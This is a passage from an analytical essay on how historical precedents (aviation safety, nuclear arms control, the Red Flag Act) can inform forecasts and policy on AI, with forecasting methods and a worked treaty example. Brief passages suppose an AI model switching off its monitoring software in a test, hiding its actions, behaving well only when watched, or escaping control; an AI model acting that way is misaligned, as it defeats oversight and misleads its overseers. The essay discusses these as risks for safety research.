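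After an aircraft crashes, investigators find out why, and manufacturers and airlines correct the fault in other aircraft. This works only if accidents are *frequent* enough to reveal the ways a design can fail. They must also be *survivable* for society, even if the passengers die, and *separate* enough that people can correct a fault after one crash before it causes many more. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the same flight-control software contributed to both crashes. Regulators then grounded the rest of the fleet until Boeing had changed the software.

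In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, examines a similar argument about nuclear power. A manager involved in Chinese infrastructure had told a forum on energy and climate change that the engineering and management practices that made air travel safe could do the same for reactors. Downer accepts that the two industries look alike. Both need complex machines to be extraordinarily reliable, and in the United States each has its own regulator, which assesses new designs before anyone uses them.

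Even the official methods are alike. A common requirement is that critical parts run for an average of at least a billion hours before they fail, but a test system would have to run for more than 114,000 years to show this. Engineers therefore test parts to a lower standard and add backups. If two parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

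Downer doubts these calculations, because a part and its backup may fail for the same reason and no test reproduces everything that matters in real use. He argues that jetliners are reliable mainly because the industry builds large numbers of nearly identical aircraft, keeps designs stable, and learns from how they perform in service. Reactors are too few and too varied to be made reliable in this way.

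Some invented figures show how large the difference could be. Suppose 5,000 aircraft of one design each fly 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 15 million hours. Fifty reactors of one design, running all year, would total 438,000 hours a year. A fault that causes an accident once every 10 million hours would cause about three accidents every two years in the aircraft, but only about one every 23 years in the reactors. Reactor accidents can also do much more damage, so waiting for them is a worse way to learn about faults.

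### Which AI harms can be investigated in this way

For AI, the four questions give different answers for different differences.

| Difference between AI and aviation | Touches the mechanism? | Effect on the conclusion | Size | Could policy remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carry passengers; AI produces text, code and decisions | No | None | Irrelevant | No need |
| People use a popular AI model far more often than one aircraft design flies | Yes | Strengthens it, because there are more failures to learn from | Large | No need |
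| Crashes are obvious, but many AI failures go unnoticed | Yes | Weakens it | Small for code that won't run, large for plausible bad advice | Partly, through audits and a duty to report failures |
| Aircraft designs last for decades, but developers often replace AI models within months | Yes | Weakens it | Large | Partly, by testing new models on old failures |
| A faulty update to an AI model can reach all its users at once | Yes | Weakens it | Largest where many essential services use one model | Partly, by releasing updates in stages |
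| Some possible AI disasters could be impossible to recover from | Yes | Defeats it for those disasters | Decisive | No, except by preventing them |

The precedent is most useful for everyday errors. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a fault that affects one in a million will show up 100 times a day. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a similar problem in medical imaging, where a model may learn to classify scans by an irrelevant mark in the image. Its developers usually discover this only when the model starts getting scans wrong. They can then look for the mark, retrain the model and check whether the error has gone. But someone has to notice that the diagnoses are wrong, and a patient with a missed tumour may not find out for years.

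Other harms are frequent and survivable but, unlike plane crashes, are not separate events. If AI screening tools gradually make it harder for older applicants to get jobs, each rejection may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of them. Investigators can still learn from such harms, but they need statistics and access to company records, so public health may be a better precedent than aviation.

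Failures that happen together are harder still. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) warned that information technology was connecting systems so closely that a single decision could have rapid effects across the world. His examples included computerised trading's contribution to the turbulence on Wall Street in 1987. If most hospitals in a country used the same AI model to set drug doses, a faulty update could harm patients in all of them before anyone had investigated the first death. Hospitals could reduce this risk by installing updates at different times or using different models, though models trained on similar data can still share a weakness.

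The aviation precedent fails for disasters that leave nobody able to apply the lesson. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic that killed most of humanity, or escaped human control for good, an accident report would be no use. Airlines also learn from near misses, and AI developers can do the same. If a model tries to switch off its monitoring software during a test, researchers can study why without anyone getting hurt. Such cases are worth collecting, but they help only if people recognise them and they have the same causes as the disaster. A model that was good at hiding what it was doing might produce very few near misses.

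The original conclusion was therefore too broad. Investigation can make AI much safer against failures that are frequent, survivable and separate, provided that people detect them and apply the lessons to new models. Aviation is encouraging for people who think such failures are the main danger, but not for those who mainly fear a single irreversible disaster. For them, the important question is whether near misses would give enough warning.

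### Whether AI is too new for any precedent

The novelty of advanced AI defeats a historical analogy only if it affects the mechanism the analogy relies on. No earlier machine could do most intellectual work, copy itself or help design its successor. Some people may think this makes checking analogies pointless, but novelty should be assessed like any other difference.

Some mechanisms depend very little on the technology. Rasmussen traced the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to decisions by people in different parts of the business, including those who managed the cargo, passengers and timetable. Each tried to keep down costs in their own area, and none could see how their decisions combined to make the ship unsafe. Rasmussen thought that commercial pressure pushes organisations towards the limits of safe practice in this way. Competing AI companies could drift in the same direction,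 because the mechanism depends on commercial pressure and divided responsibility, whatever the companies make.

Novelty is a much stronger objection when the mechanism depends on how the machine behaves. Aircraft wreckage does not try to mislead investigators. An AI system with aims of its own might behave well whenever it could tell that people were examining it, in which case the methods that worked for aircraft could give false reassurance. Unlike an objection that only claims AI is unprecedented, this one includes a specific feature of AI and an explanation of what it would interrupt.

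Ignorance also matters more when the conclusion is bolder. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected this argument because people knew so little about other properties that might matter. Susan Stebbing found it "not unplausible" because Reid had claimed so little. Similarly, our ignorance about future AI is a better objection to the claim that AI *will* become as safe as aviation than to the claim that it *could*.

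Anyone who rejects every precedent because AI is new also has to give up the ones they like. They can't dismiss the history of nuclear weapons for that reason and then say that AI will create plenty of jobs because earlier technologies did.

### When a verdict expires

A verdict on an analogy applies only under the conditions the checker examined. If gas in a tube slows until its flow is smooth, the Reynolds analogy stops working, even though the gas and the tube have not changed. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a similar problem with a model that has learned to recognise COVID-19 from its symptoms. As the virus mutates, those symptoms may become less common, and the model may start to make mistakes even though nobody has altered it.

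This is a particular problem for AI because the technology changes quickly. Rasmussen observed that technology was changing much faster than management, and that legislation and regulation were slower still to respond. A government could study aviation, set up an agency to investigate AI accidents, and find that the conditions that justified the agency no longer held by the time it opened.

The checker should therefore date each verdict and list the changes that would be reason to reconsider it. For the aviation precedent, these might include developers replacing models before investigators can finish their reports, or most of a country's hospitals coming to depend on one model. Other changes would strengthen the precedent. For example, if developers had to release updates in stages and report serious failures, more AI accidents would be separate and visible.

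The source case can change too. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening broke off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, but Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, considers it ominous that such a simple and preventable manufacturing or maintenance error could endanger a flight. If aviation becomes less safe while it still investigates its accidents, then investigation alone was never enough to keep it safe. Manufacturers also need a reason to keep acting on old lessons, and anyone who uses aviation as a precedent would have to ask whether AI companies have such a reason.

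## Detecting motivated reasoning in the choice of precedents

The questions about differences are of little use if people ask them only about precedents they dislike, as Ball and Bundy did in the argument over Vietnam. *Motivated reasoning* means searching for and judging evidence in a way that favours a conclusion the person already wants. It doesn't have to be dishonest, and people often don't notice they are doing it.

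Suppose a member of Congress compares Saddam Hussein to Hitler in a January 1991 speech and votes for war. She could give the same speech for different reasons. She may have concluded from Munich that Iraq would attack again, in which case the analogy formed her belief. She may have already supported the war out of loyalty to a Republican president and found Munich afterwards to defend her view. Or she may have mentioned Hitler only because she expected the comparison to persuade voters.

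Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, studied how members of Congress used the Munich and Vietnam analogies in that debate. They concluded that ideology and party determined how members chose, and that members mostly added the analogies afterwards as justification.

The evidence about the public is harder to interpret. *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war* used national surveys from before and during the war with Iraq. People's generation affected whether they thought the Second World War or Vietnam was the more relevant precedent, and that choice was strongly related to whether they supported the war. Generation itself was only weakly related to support. This doesn't show that people picked the analogy to match their opinion, because we would also expect a weak relation if the choice of analogy shaped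 their opinion. Suppose older people were 10 percentage points more likely to choose the Second World War, and choosing it made someone 60 points more likely to support the war. Older people would then be only 6 points more likely to support it.

### Whether analogies persuade

Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, ran three experiments with 4,444 American adults. Participants read about an invented crisis in 2030 and the president's response. In one scenario, China invaded Taiwan and the president chose a strong military response. Some participants also read that he had justified this by comparing the invasion to Hitler's demands at Munich. Other scenarios used analogies to the Cuban missile crisis, the Bosnian War, Vietnam and the Philippine–American War. The table shows the average effect of adding an analogy, compared with giving no reason.

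| Participants' belief | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The president chose the best strategy | 7.4 |
| The policy will probably succeed | 7.8 |
| Its benefits outweigh its costs | 5.8 |
| There is a moral obligation to intervene | 4.6 |
| The president has qualities such as competence and knowledge of history | 14.2 |

The largest effect was on what people thought of the president, so a leader has a reason to cite history even when it adds nothing to the case for the policy.

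Comparing analogies with giving no reason makes them look more persuasive than they are. In the third experiment, some participants read that the president had relied on his gut instinct, and others that he had followed the advice of experts at the State and Defense Departments. The Munich analogy persuaded people more than gut instinct did, but there was no clear difference between Munich and expert advice. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), adds that appeals to experts work through similar mechanisms. The Vietnam and Philippine analogies had no significant effect, probably because they were arguments against overthrowing Iran's government, while the president had chosen a limited strike on its nuclear facilities.

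Analogies can also fail when people already have firm views. In April 2011, a few weeks after the Fukushima accident, Greenpeace displayed a banner in New York's Grand Central station that read "Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?" Indian Point was a nuclear plant near the city. Boscarino (2016), in *Chernobyl. Fukushima. Indian Point?*, tested this kind of message in a survey of 2,544 American adults. One group answered questions about nuclear power with no introduction. The others first heard about Fukushima, alone or with a comparison to Chernobyl or the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania.

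Hearing about the accidents made no significant difference overall. Among Republicans, who already tended to favour nuclear power, 75% of those who heard about the accidents called it safe and 49% strongly supported it, compared with 65% and 35% of those who did not. But among people living within 50 miles of a nuclear plant, 28% of those who heard about the accidents wanted more nuclear power, compared with 34% of those who did not.

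Boscarino suggests that Republicans were defending a position their party held. That is possible, but the introductions also mentioned that some people consider nuclear power a reliable domestic source of energy. The group without an introduction never heard this argument, so Republicans may have been responding to it rather than reacting against the mention of accidents.

Bohan and Keane (2005), in *Boosting Analogical Arguments*, compared analogies with factual arguments. They first asked 15 students in Dublin for arguments in favour of twelve propositions. Only 17 of the 632 arguments were analogies. Bohan and Keane then turned some of the factual arguments into analogies. For example, one factual argument for the claim that many astronauts will die trying to reach Mars was that space travel has many unforeseen dangers, and the analogy was that polar travel does. Other students rated how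 convincing the arguments were from 1 to 7. Factual arguments averaged 4.1 and analogies 3.58. In a second experiment with 120 students, the averages were 4.55 and 4.12, and simplifying the analogies did not make them more convincing.

Students in the second experiment also tended to rate arguments higher when they agreed with the proposition (a correlation of 0.42), although they were told to ignore their own opinions. Bohan and Keane thought this correlation was too low to suggest bias. That seems generous, though the correlation may be partly due to more plausible propositions having better arguments.

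An analogy seems to persuade people more than giving no reason, about as much as expert advice, and less than a direct fact. Direct facts about advanced AI are scarce, so precedents are unusually attractive to every side in this debate.

### How each side's precedents suit it

In January 2025 OpenAI published an economic blueprint for the United States. It blamed regulation such as Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of a car with a flag, for stunting the British car industry. PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Blueprint’ Calls on US to ‘Act Big’ on AI* quotes OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who contrasted this with an American approach that combined private vision with "public-sector enlightenment". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, called the document "highly disingenuous".

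The precedent is weaker than it sounds. Parliament passed the Act to control heavy steam vehicles, about twenty years before the first petrol cars, although it did hamper early motorists until 1896. In the American half of the story, Congress did not pass a general car safety law until 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads.

By April 2026 the company was using a different precedent. OpenAI argued in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" as AI moves towards superintelligence. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* that Altman, the company's chief executive, compared what was needed to the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's 1930s programme of public works, welfare and regulation. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders had suggested that superintelligence would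 probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. An atomic inspectorate, the early car industry and the New Deal imply very different amounts of regulation. The company could reply that it was answering three different questions, about catastrophe, growth and how to share the gains.

People who campaign for AI safety prefer to compare AI to nuclear weapons. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, later helped adapt the doctrine of mutual assured destruction to AI. Such comparisons suggest from the outset that the danger is enormous, which sceptics dispute. They also leave out the fact that deterrence did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads, which is awkward for anyone who wants to slow AI down.

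Sceptics are just as selective. Mueller lists failed warnings but leaves out the scientists who warned before 2020 that a new coronavirus might cause a pandemic. Lind compares AI fears to a "Covid panic", though Covid killed millions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, compare it to electricity, a technology that spread gradually.

This match between precedent and position doesn't prove that anyone chose a precedent to fit a view they already held, because it is equally good evidence that they formed the view from the precedent. Someone who concluded from the history of the car that regulation stunts new industries would oppose heavy regulation of AI and would also talk about cars. A better sign of motivated reasoning is that none of these people gives much space to the parts of their own precedent that an opponent would use.

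In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) are unusually open about how they chose their precedent. They draw mainly on nuclear arms control and say they put clarity and practical use ahead of finding the most exact analogy. They mention chemical weapons treaties and telecommunications standards as alternatives, but think using several frameworks would break up their argument. They say they prefer the nuclear analogy because the stakes are comparable, it has the longest record of hostile superpowers successfully building trust and checking on each other, and AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence.

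Readers benefit from this openness because they know which other cases to look up. But the reason about intuitions concerns what is easy to explain, and the reason about the record comes close to choosing a case because it succeeded. For simplicity, the paper also uses nuclear policy to represent policy on chemical and biological weapons. This hides the discouraging case of the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Biological research resembles AI more than missiles do in that it happens in ordinary laboratories and has many peaceful uses.

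### Why a motive does not refute an argument

Some critics of OpenAI's 2026 paper focused on the company's interests. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, points out that the paper was released when OpenAI faced growing competition and was preparing to go public. Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, instead judges the proposals themselves, praising those that would cut regulation and rejecting central planning and redistribution as old ideas that have failed. His article appeared in *Reason*, a free-market magazine, so a critic could just as easily attribute his verdict to his politics.

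Neither explanation would show that the verdict is wrong. Whether the Red Flag Act held back British cars depends on what happened in Britain, no matter who cites it. Ball wanted to keep the United States out of a land war in Vietnam, but his list of differences between Vietnam and Korea was still correct. If we rejected every argument made by someone with an interest in its conclusion, we would have almost no arguments about AI left, since researchers, campaigners and journalists also have careers and reputations at stake.

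A reader should infer less from a good precedent if the person who found it had a motive to find one. Suppose that 5% of irrelevant past cases closely match AI by luck. If someone picks one case at random and it matches closely, that is some evidence that the case is relevant. But someone who looks through 20 cases has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one close match even if all 20 are irrelevant, and the reader sees only the match. Accidental bias in the selection of cases has a similar effect, but someone with a motive will keep searching until they find what they want. Readers can correct for this by checking whether the precedent's mechanism applies to AI and by looking for cases the person left out.

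### Tests a reader can run

**Private and public use.** If people mention a precedent only in speeches, they probably chose it to persuade. Khong used this test on Johnson's advisers, who also talked about Korea in private. Evidence of private use is patchy for AI, but lawsuits sometimes provide it. In a 2015 email released in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, Altman asked Musk about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI", a very different precedent from the car industry, which OpenAI used publicly ten years later. Because of that gap, and because Altman meant a large, ambitious project, the email shows only that OpenAI's leaders have considered precedents besides those the company uses in public.

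The test can't show whether someone reached a belief through an analogy or only uses the analogy to defend it, because people also defend their beliefs to themselves. Checking dates helps. If a company settled its position on regulation in March and the car analogy first appears in a draft from June, the company did not get its position from the analogy.

Researchers who have already read the documents can easily persuade themselves that the documents confirm what they expected. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose in *Predicting the Past* that historians write down what they expect to find, and how confident they are, before they open an archive. Scholars who disagree can also agree beforehand on which documents would support each side. One historian had concluded that the dispute over Britain's First World War debts to the United States was effectively over by 1940, but later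 archival work found that it caused friction for decades. Nobody had made the claim as an explicit prediction, so it was hard to learn from the mistake. The proposal is sensible, but no results yet show that it makes historians more accurate.

**Ask for the best opposing precedent, and judge both by the same standard.** Someone who relies on the Red Flag Act should be able to name the case that a well-informed opponent would use, such as the decades of road deaths before 1966. If they can offer only a silly one, they probably haven't looked. Then take each objection they make to the opposing case and try it on their own:

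- A company may object that nuclear weapons have one purpose while AI has thousands. A car has one main purpose too.
- A campaigner may object that cars can't copy themselves or resist control. Warheads can't either.
- A sceptic may object that campaigners pick only the frightening cases. Mueller picked only the false alarms.

An objection that defeats both precedents may still be right, but nobody can use it against just one of them.

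This test has experimental support, though not with historical analogies. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite results on whether it deters murder. People rated the study that supported their view as better research, even when told to be fair and unbiased. The bias largely disappeared among those who had to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had been the opposite. A reader can ask the same question about a precedent, such as whether the story of the red flag would still seem relevant if British cars had flourished under it.

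**One check is to ask in advance which new fact would change the verdict.** Alexander raised this question at the swine flu meeting of March 1976, but it went unanswered. According to Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *Sencer Decides*, Sencer, who was chairing, did not draw him out, and Alexander was so mild that some members later only vaguely remembered him mentioning stockpiling. Another member, Reuel Stallones, summed up the case for acting: a new strain had spread between people, every earlier new strain had led to a pandemic, and for once there was time to vaccinate everyone. "If we believe in preventive medicine," he said, "we have no choice."

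Stallones later explained his logic with four boxes, according to the National Academies edition of the book. Public health was safe with a vaccination programme whether or not a pandemic came, but safe without one only if no pandemic came. On this view, no news about the virus could have changed the decision, short of proof that a pandemic was impossible. The boxes left out the harm a vaccine might do, which was Alexander's reason for wanting to wait.

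A full answer to Alexander's question must include what evidence would matter, when it might arrive, why it would matter, and what people would do instead. Neustadt and Fineberg thought it was even better to get experts to state probabilities, because two people who give different numbers have to explain why. They recommended Alexander's question for experts who refuse to give them, as Sencer and Cooper had done with some pride.

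Here are answers that people on each side of the AI debate could give:

| Precedent | Fact that would count against it | What the speaker would then do |
|---|---|---|
| Early cars | Serious AI accidents become common in lightly regulated countries and stay rare elsewhere | Support safety rules before release |
| Mutual assured destruction | Governments repeatedly fail to detect each other's largest AI projects | Stop relying on deterrence to prevent a race |
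| Failed warnings of catastrophe | An AI system escapes its developer's control and causes many deaths before anyone can stop it | Stop treating such warnings as false alarms |

The last answer comes very late, so a sceptic should look for an earlier sign. Anyone who can't think of a fact that would change their mind is probably not relying on the precedent.

Committing to an answer doesn't guarantee that people will keep to it. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, summarises what the psychologist Philip Tetlock found when events surprised experts who had already given odds. Those odds implied how far the experts should change their minds. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas, moved about 59% of that distance, while "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, moved only 19%. If their odds implied that confidence in a theory should drop from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would drop to about 62% and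 a typical hedgehog to about 74%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident. Asking people beforehand may be useful mainly because others can then see when they fail to change their minds.

**People who don't know the outcome can rate the similarity.** Once people know that a policy failed, they tend to notice whatever made it look doomed. One person can therefore describe each case without its outcome, and others can rate how closely its mechanism matches the one expected in AI. For the Red Flag Act, the description might read: "A government restricts a new kind of vehicle because it frightens horses and damages roads. Foreign competitors face fewer restrictions." It should leave out names and dramatic details, since Gilovich's students reacted to details as trivial as the name of a briefing room. If the advocate rates the match at 9 out of 10 and most of the blind raters give it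 4, the advocate needs to explain what the others missed.

Blind rating works best with obscure cases. Almost anyone would recognise Hiroshima however it was disguised, and a language model is a poor blind rater because its training data probably includes how most of the cases ended. Gill and colleagues suggest a related exercise, a tournament in which historians predict the contents of newly released documents that only the organisers have seen. This would test the historians' judgement without hindsight. Nobody has yet shown that blind ratings pick out better precedents for AI, but they do give a forecaster similarity scores that don't come from the person who favours a particular precedent.

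## Turning a set of cases into a forecast

When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials relied on one precedent, the British oil port of Milford Haven. They thought it was the most comparable site and looked no further. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, use this case to show that people without a procedure find one analogy that supports their forecast and stop searching.

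### Structured analogies

In a procedure from the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, experts choose the cases, and an administrator who has no say in that choice turns them into a forecast.

1. The administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target and lists its possible outcomes, with advice from unbiased experts or from experts with opposing biases.
2. The administrator recruits at least five experts who are likely to know of similar situations.
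3. Each expert describes as many analogous cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences between each case and the target, then rates the similarity from 0 (none) to 10 (high).
5. The expert matches the outcome of each case to the closest outcome on the administrator's list.
6. The administrator applies a rule chosen beforehand.

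The study's rule was to use the outcome of the case that the expert had rated most similar as the forecast. If two cases tied, the administrator chose the outcome with the most support from that expert's analogies.

One expert, for example, had to predict how a hostile bid for a telephone company would end, and listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover had the highest rating and matched the outcome "succeeds at about the price offered", so that was the forecast. The rule did not use the other two cases, which matched different outcomes. Green and Armstrong also tried four rules that used every case, and these did slightly worse.

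They used a rule because they thought experts have useful knowledge but don't process complex information reliably. In 22 cases, experts listed and rated their analogies, then made a prediction that was inconsistent with them.

The rule produces one forecast per expert, and the study scored each forecast separately. An administrator with five experts therefore needs a way to combine their forecasts. If two are "yes" and three are "no", the administrator could report 40%, but that figure measures how much the experts disagree and may be a poor estimate of the probability.

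In *semi-structured analogies*, the experts still list and rate their cases, but they make the final forecast themselves. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) used this method to ask 20 experts about two government schemes in an EU country. One question was what percentage of eligible students would buy a laptop if the state paid up to €400 towards it. *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* (Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami) used the same method to ask business students how many objectives a space mission would achieve.

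This version lets an expert adjust for differences that a single rating can't express. For example, an expert might think an old case is very similar to AI but expect a different outcome because satellites have since made cheating easier to detect. However, this version also lets experts ignore the cases if they dislike what the cases imply.

### Reference class forecasting

Green and Armstrong's rule gives a single outcome without a probability, whereas *reference class forecasting* gives a distribution of outcomes. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past cases, finds out how their outcomes were distributed, and decides where the new case belongs in that distribution.

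*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), by the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, illustrates the idea with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team designing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. When asked how long similar teams had taken, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later. Its members had taken what Kahneman calls the *inside view*, basing their estimates on the details of their own plan. The expert's answer about other teams was the *outside view*.

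Since 2004 the British government has required this kind of forecast for large transport projects. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used the cost overruns of 172 completed road projects to work out how much planners should add to a new road's budget. Planners add 15% if they will accept a 50% risk of overspending, 32% for a 20% risk, and 45% for a 10% risk. They may add less only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors did.

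The method is harder to apply to AI, partly because there is no set of 172 AI treaties to count. Flyvbjerg also concedes that choosing a class for new and unfamiliar technologies is difficult, and that past cases may not predict an outcome more extreme than any of them.

### Giving closer cases more weight

When there are only a few cases and none is very close, a forecaster has to decide whether to count them all equally. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) proposed *similarity-based forecasting* in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*. This method uses a reference class but takes account of how similar each member is to the target. They tested it on film revenues. Dan Lovallo explains in McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’* that they chose 40 reference films by genre, actors and story line. People who had seen only a poster and a line or two about a new film rated how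 similar it was to those 40. The researchers then added the ratings to a statistical model that included facts such as the film's budget.

The raters needed no expertise in the film business because they did not have to predict anything. Lovallo offered the method to the head of a studio, who normally compared a new film with one earlier film and never with more than two. The studio head turned it down, even as a free trial, because he did not want evidence that he should have made different choices.

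For a question with a few possible outcomes, the simplest calculation is a weighted share:

weighted share = sum of (similarity × outcome) ÷ sum of similarity

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If every case has the same rating, the formula gives the share of cases in which the event happened. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, explain the formula with a doctor whose past patients differ from the new one in age and heart condition. They show that it follows mainly from two assumptions. The order of the cases must not matter, and if one set of cases gives a forecast of 20% and another gives 40%, the two sets together must give a forecast in between. Their proof covers questions with at least three possible outcomes.

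### A worked example: will the major powers accept inspected limits on AI?

The administrator has to specify in the description what would count. Suppose the question is whether, within ten years of the first formal proposal, the United States and China will both sign a treaty that sets binding limits on advanced AI and lets inspectors visit the places it covers. A formal proposal is one in which a government puts terms to other governments. For the past cases, the major powers that must sign are the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia.

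The similarity ratings below are illustrative, and no panel of experts produced them.

| Subject of the talks | First formal proposal | Agreement | Inspected limits within ten years? | Similarity to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | 1946 | None | No | 8 |
| Nuclear tests | 1954 | 1963, no on-site inspection | No | 5 |
| Military use of Antarctica | 1958 | 1959, with inspection | Yes | 2 |
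| Limits on long-range missiles and missile defences | 1964 | 1972, no on-site inspection | No | 5 |
| Biological weapons | 1968 | 1972, no on-site inspection | No | 7 |
| Chemical weapons | 1969 | 1993, with inspection | No, too late | 7 |
| Intermediate-range missiles | 1981 | 1987, with inspection | Yes | 3 |
| Cuts in long-range nuclear weapons | 1982 | 1991, with inspection | Yes | 4 |

Technologies with both civilian and military uses get the highest ratings, because inspectors might see commercial secrets and because permitted activities are hard to tell from forbidden ones. Antarctica gets the lowest rating because neither power had to give up much there.

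Three of the eight cases ended in inspected limits within ten years, so the plain share is 3/8, or 37.5%. The similarity ratings for all eight cases add up to 41, and the ratings for the three successes add up to 9 (2 + 3 + 4), so the weighted share is 9/41, or 22%. Under Green and Armstrong's rule, the forecast would be "no", because that was the outcome of the most similar case, atomic energy.

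A small sample can make a share look more certain than it is. None of Mueller's six warnings of catastrophe came true, but the next one still could. A standard correction, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is (k + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of cases and k is the number in which the event happened. This adds one imaginary case in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. For Mueller's warnings it gives 1/8, or 12.5%, instead of zero. For the eight sets of talks it gives 4/10, or 40%.

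The correction assumes that, before anyone looked at the cases, every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. People who already think rivals rarely let inspectors in would start from a lower rate. The weighted share has no such correction, and Billot and colleagues warn that their formula may be unreasonable for very small sets of cases. With only one case, the formula gives that case's outcome a probability of 100%.

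The forecast also depends heavily on whether the question requires on-site inspection. Three of the five "no" cases did produce binding limits within ten years, but without on-site inspection. With the same ratings, the weighted shares are 22% for limits with inspection, 41% for limits without it, and 37% for no agreement in that time. Someone who asked only about binding limits would therefore get 63%. All these figures assume that a government makes a formal proposal.

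### How far the answer moves

Dropping one case at a time shows whether the result depends on any of them.

| Case dropped | Plain share | Weighted share | (k + 1)/(n + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| Atomic energy | 43% | 27% | 44% |
| Nuclear tests | 43% | 25% | 44% |
| Antarctica | 29% | 18% | 33% |
| Limits on long-range missiles | 43% | 25% | 44% |
| Biological weapons | 43% | 26% | 44% |
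| Chemical weapons | 43% | 26% | 44% |
| Intermediate-range missiles | 29% | 16% | 33% |
| Cuts in long-range weapons | 29% | 14% | 33% |

No single case changes the weighted share by more than about nine percentage points, but the ratings matter more. All three successes have low ratings, as one would expect if the rater wanted a pessimistic answer. Another rater might think that an AI treaty would mainly limit advanced chips, which inspectors could count much as they counted missiles. That rater might give 8 to the cuts in long-range weapons, 7 to intermediate-range missiles, 6 to the earlier missile limits, 5 each to atomic energy, nuclear tests and chemical weapons, 3 to biological weapons and 2 to Antarctica. These ratings also add up to 41, but the successes now account for 17 of those points, so the weighted share rises to 41%. Under Green and Armstrong's rule, the forecast would now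 be "yes", because the most similar case is a success.

Even raters who agree on the numbers can disagree about how much weight each number should carry. Doubling every rating doesn't change the forecast, but squaring every rating does. If a case rated 8 should count four times as much as a case rated 4, instead of twice as much, the original ratings have to be squared, and the forecast becomes 29/241, or 12%. Billot and colleagues say their theory doesn't determine which measure of similarity to use. *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) proposes estimating it from the data. This could work for a hospital with thousands of patients, but eight sets of talks are far too few.

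The choice of start date can affect the forecast as much as the ratings do. The chemical weapons talks count as a failure if counting starts in 1969, when the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a ban on both chemical and biological weapons. If counting starts in 1984, when the United States presented a full draft treaty, the 1993 agreement came within nine years and the talks count as a success. The plain share then rises to 50% and the weighted share to 39%.

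The list also favours success, because proposals that led nowhere are easier to forget. The Soviet Union proposed general disarmament in 1959, the United Nations called for an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons in 1993, and Russia and China proposed banning weapons in space in 2008. None of these led to a treaty within ten years. Adding them lowers the plain share to 3/11, or 27%. If their ratings are 2, 6 and 5, the weighted share falls to 17%. Adding the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the original list as a success would instead raise the plain share to 4/9, or 44%. It was left out because its compulsory inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, while the major powers kept their weapons.

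Leaving a case out has the same effect as rating its similarity at zero, so weighting does not solve the reference class problem. But with weighting, each judgement of similarity becomes a number that others can dispute. Lovallo advises getting everyone, including the most senior decision maker, to agree on the cases before they see the result. The same should apply to the ratings, the dates and the rule.

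### What the range measures

These changes produce weighted shares between 12% and 41%. That range shows how much the forecast depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently. It is not a confidence interval, so we can't conclude that the true probability has a 90% chance of lying inside it. Trying more variations would probably widen the range without adding any information about treaties.

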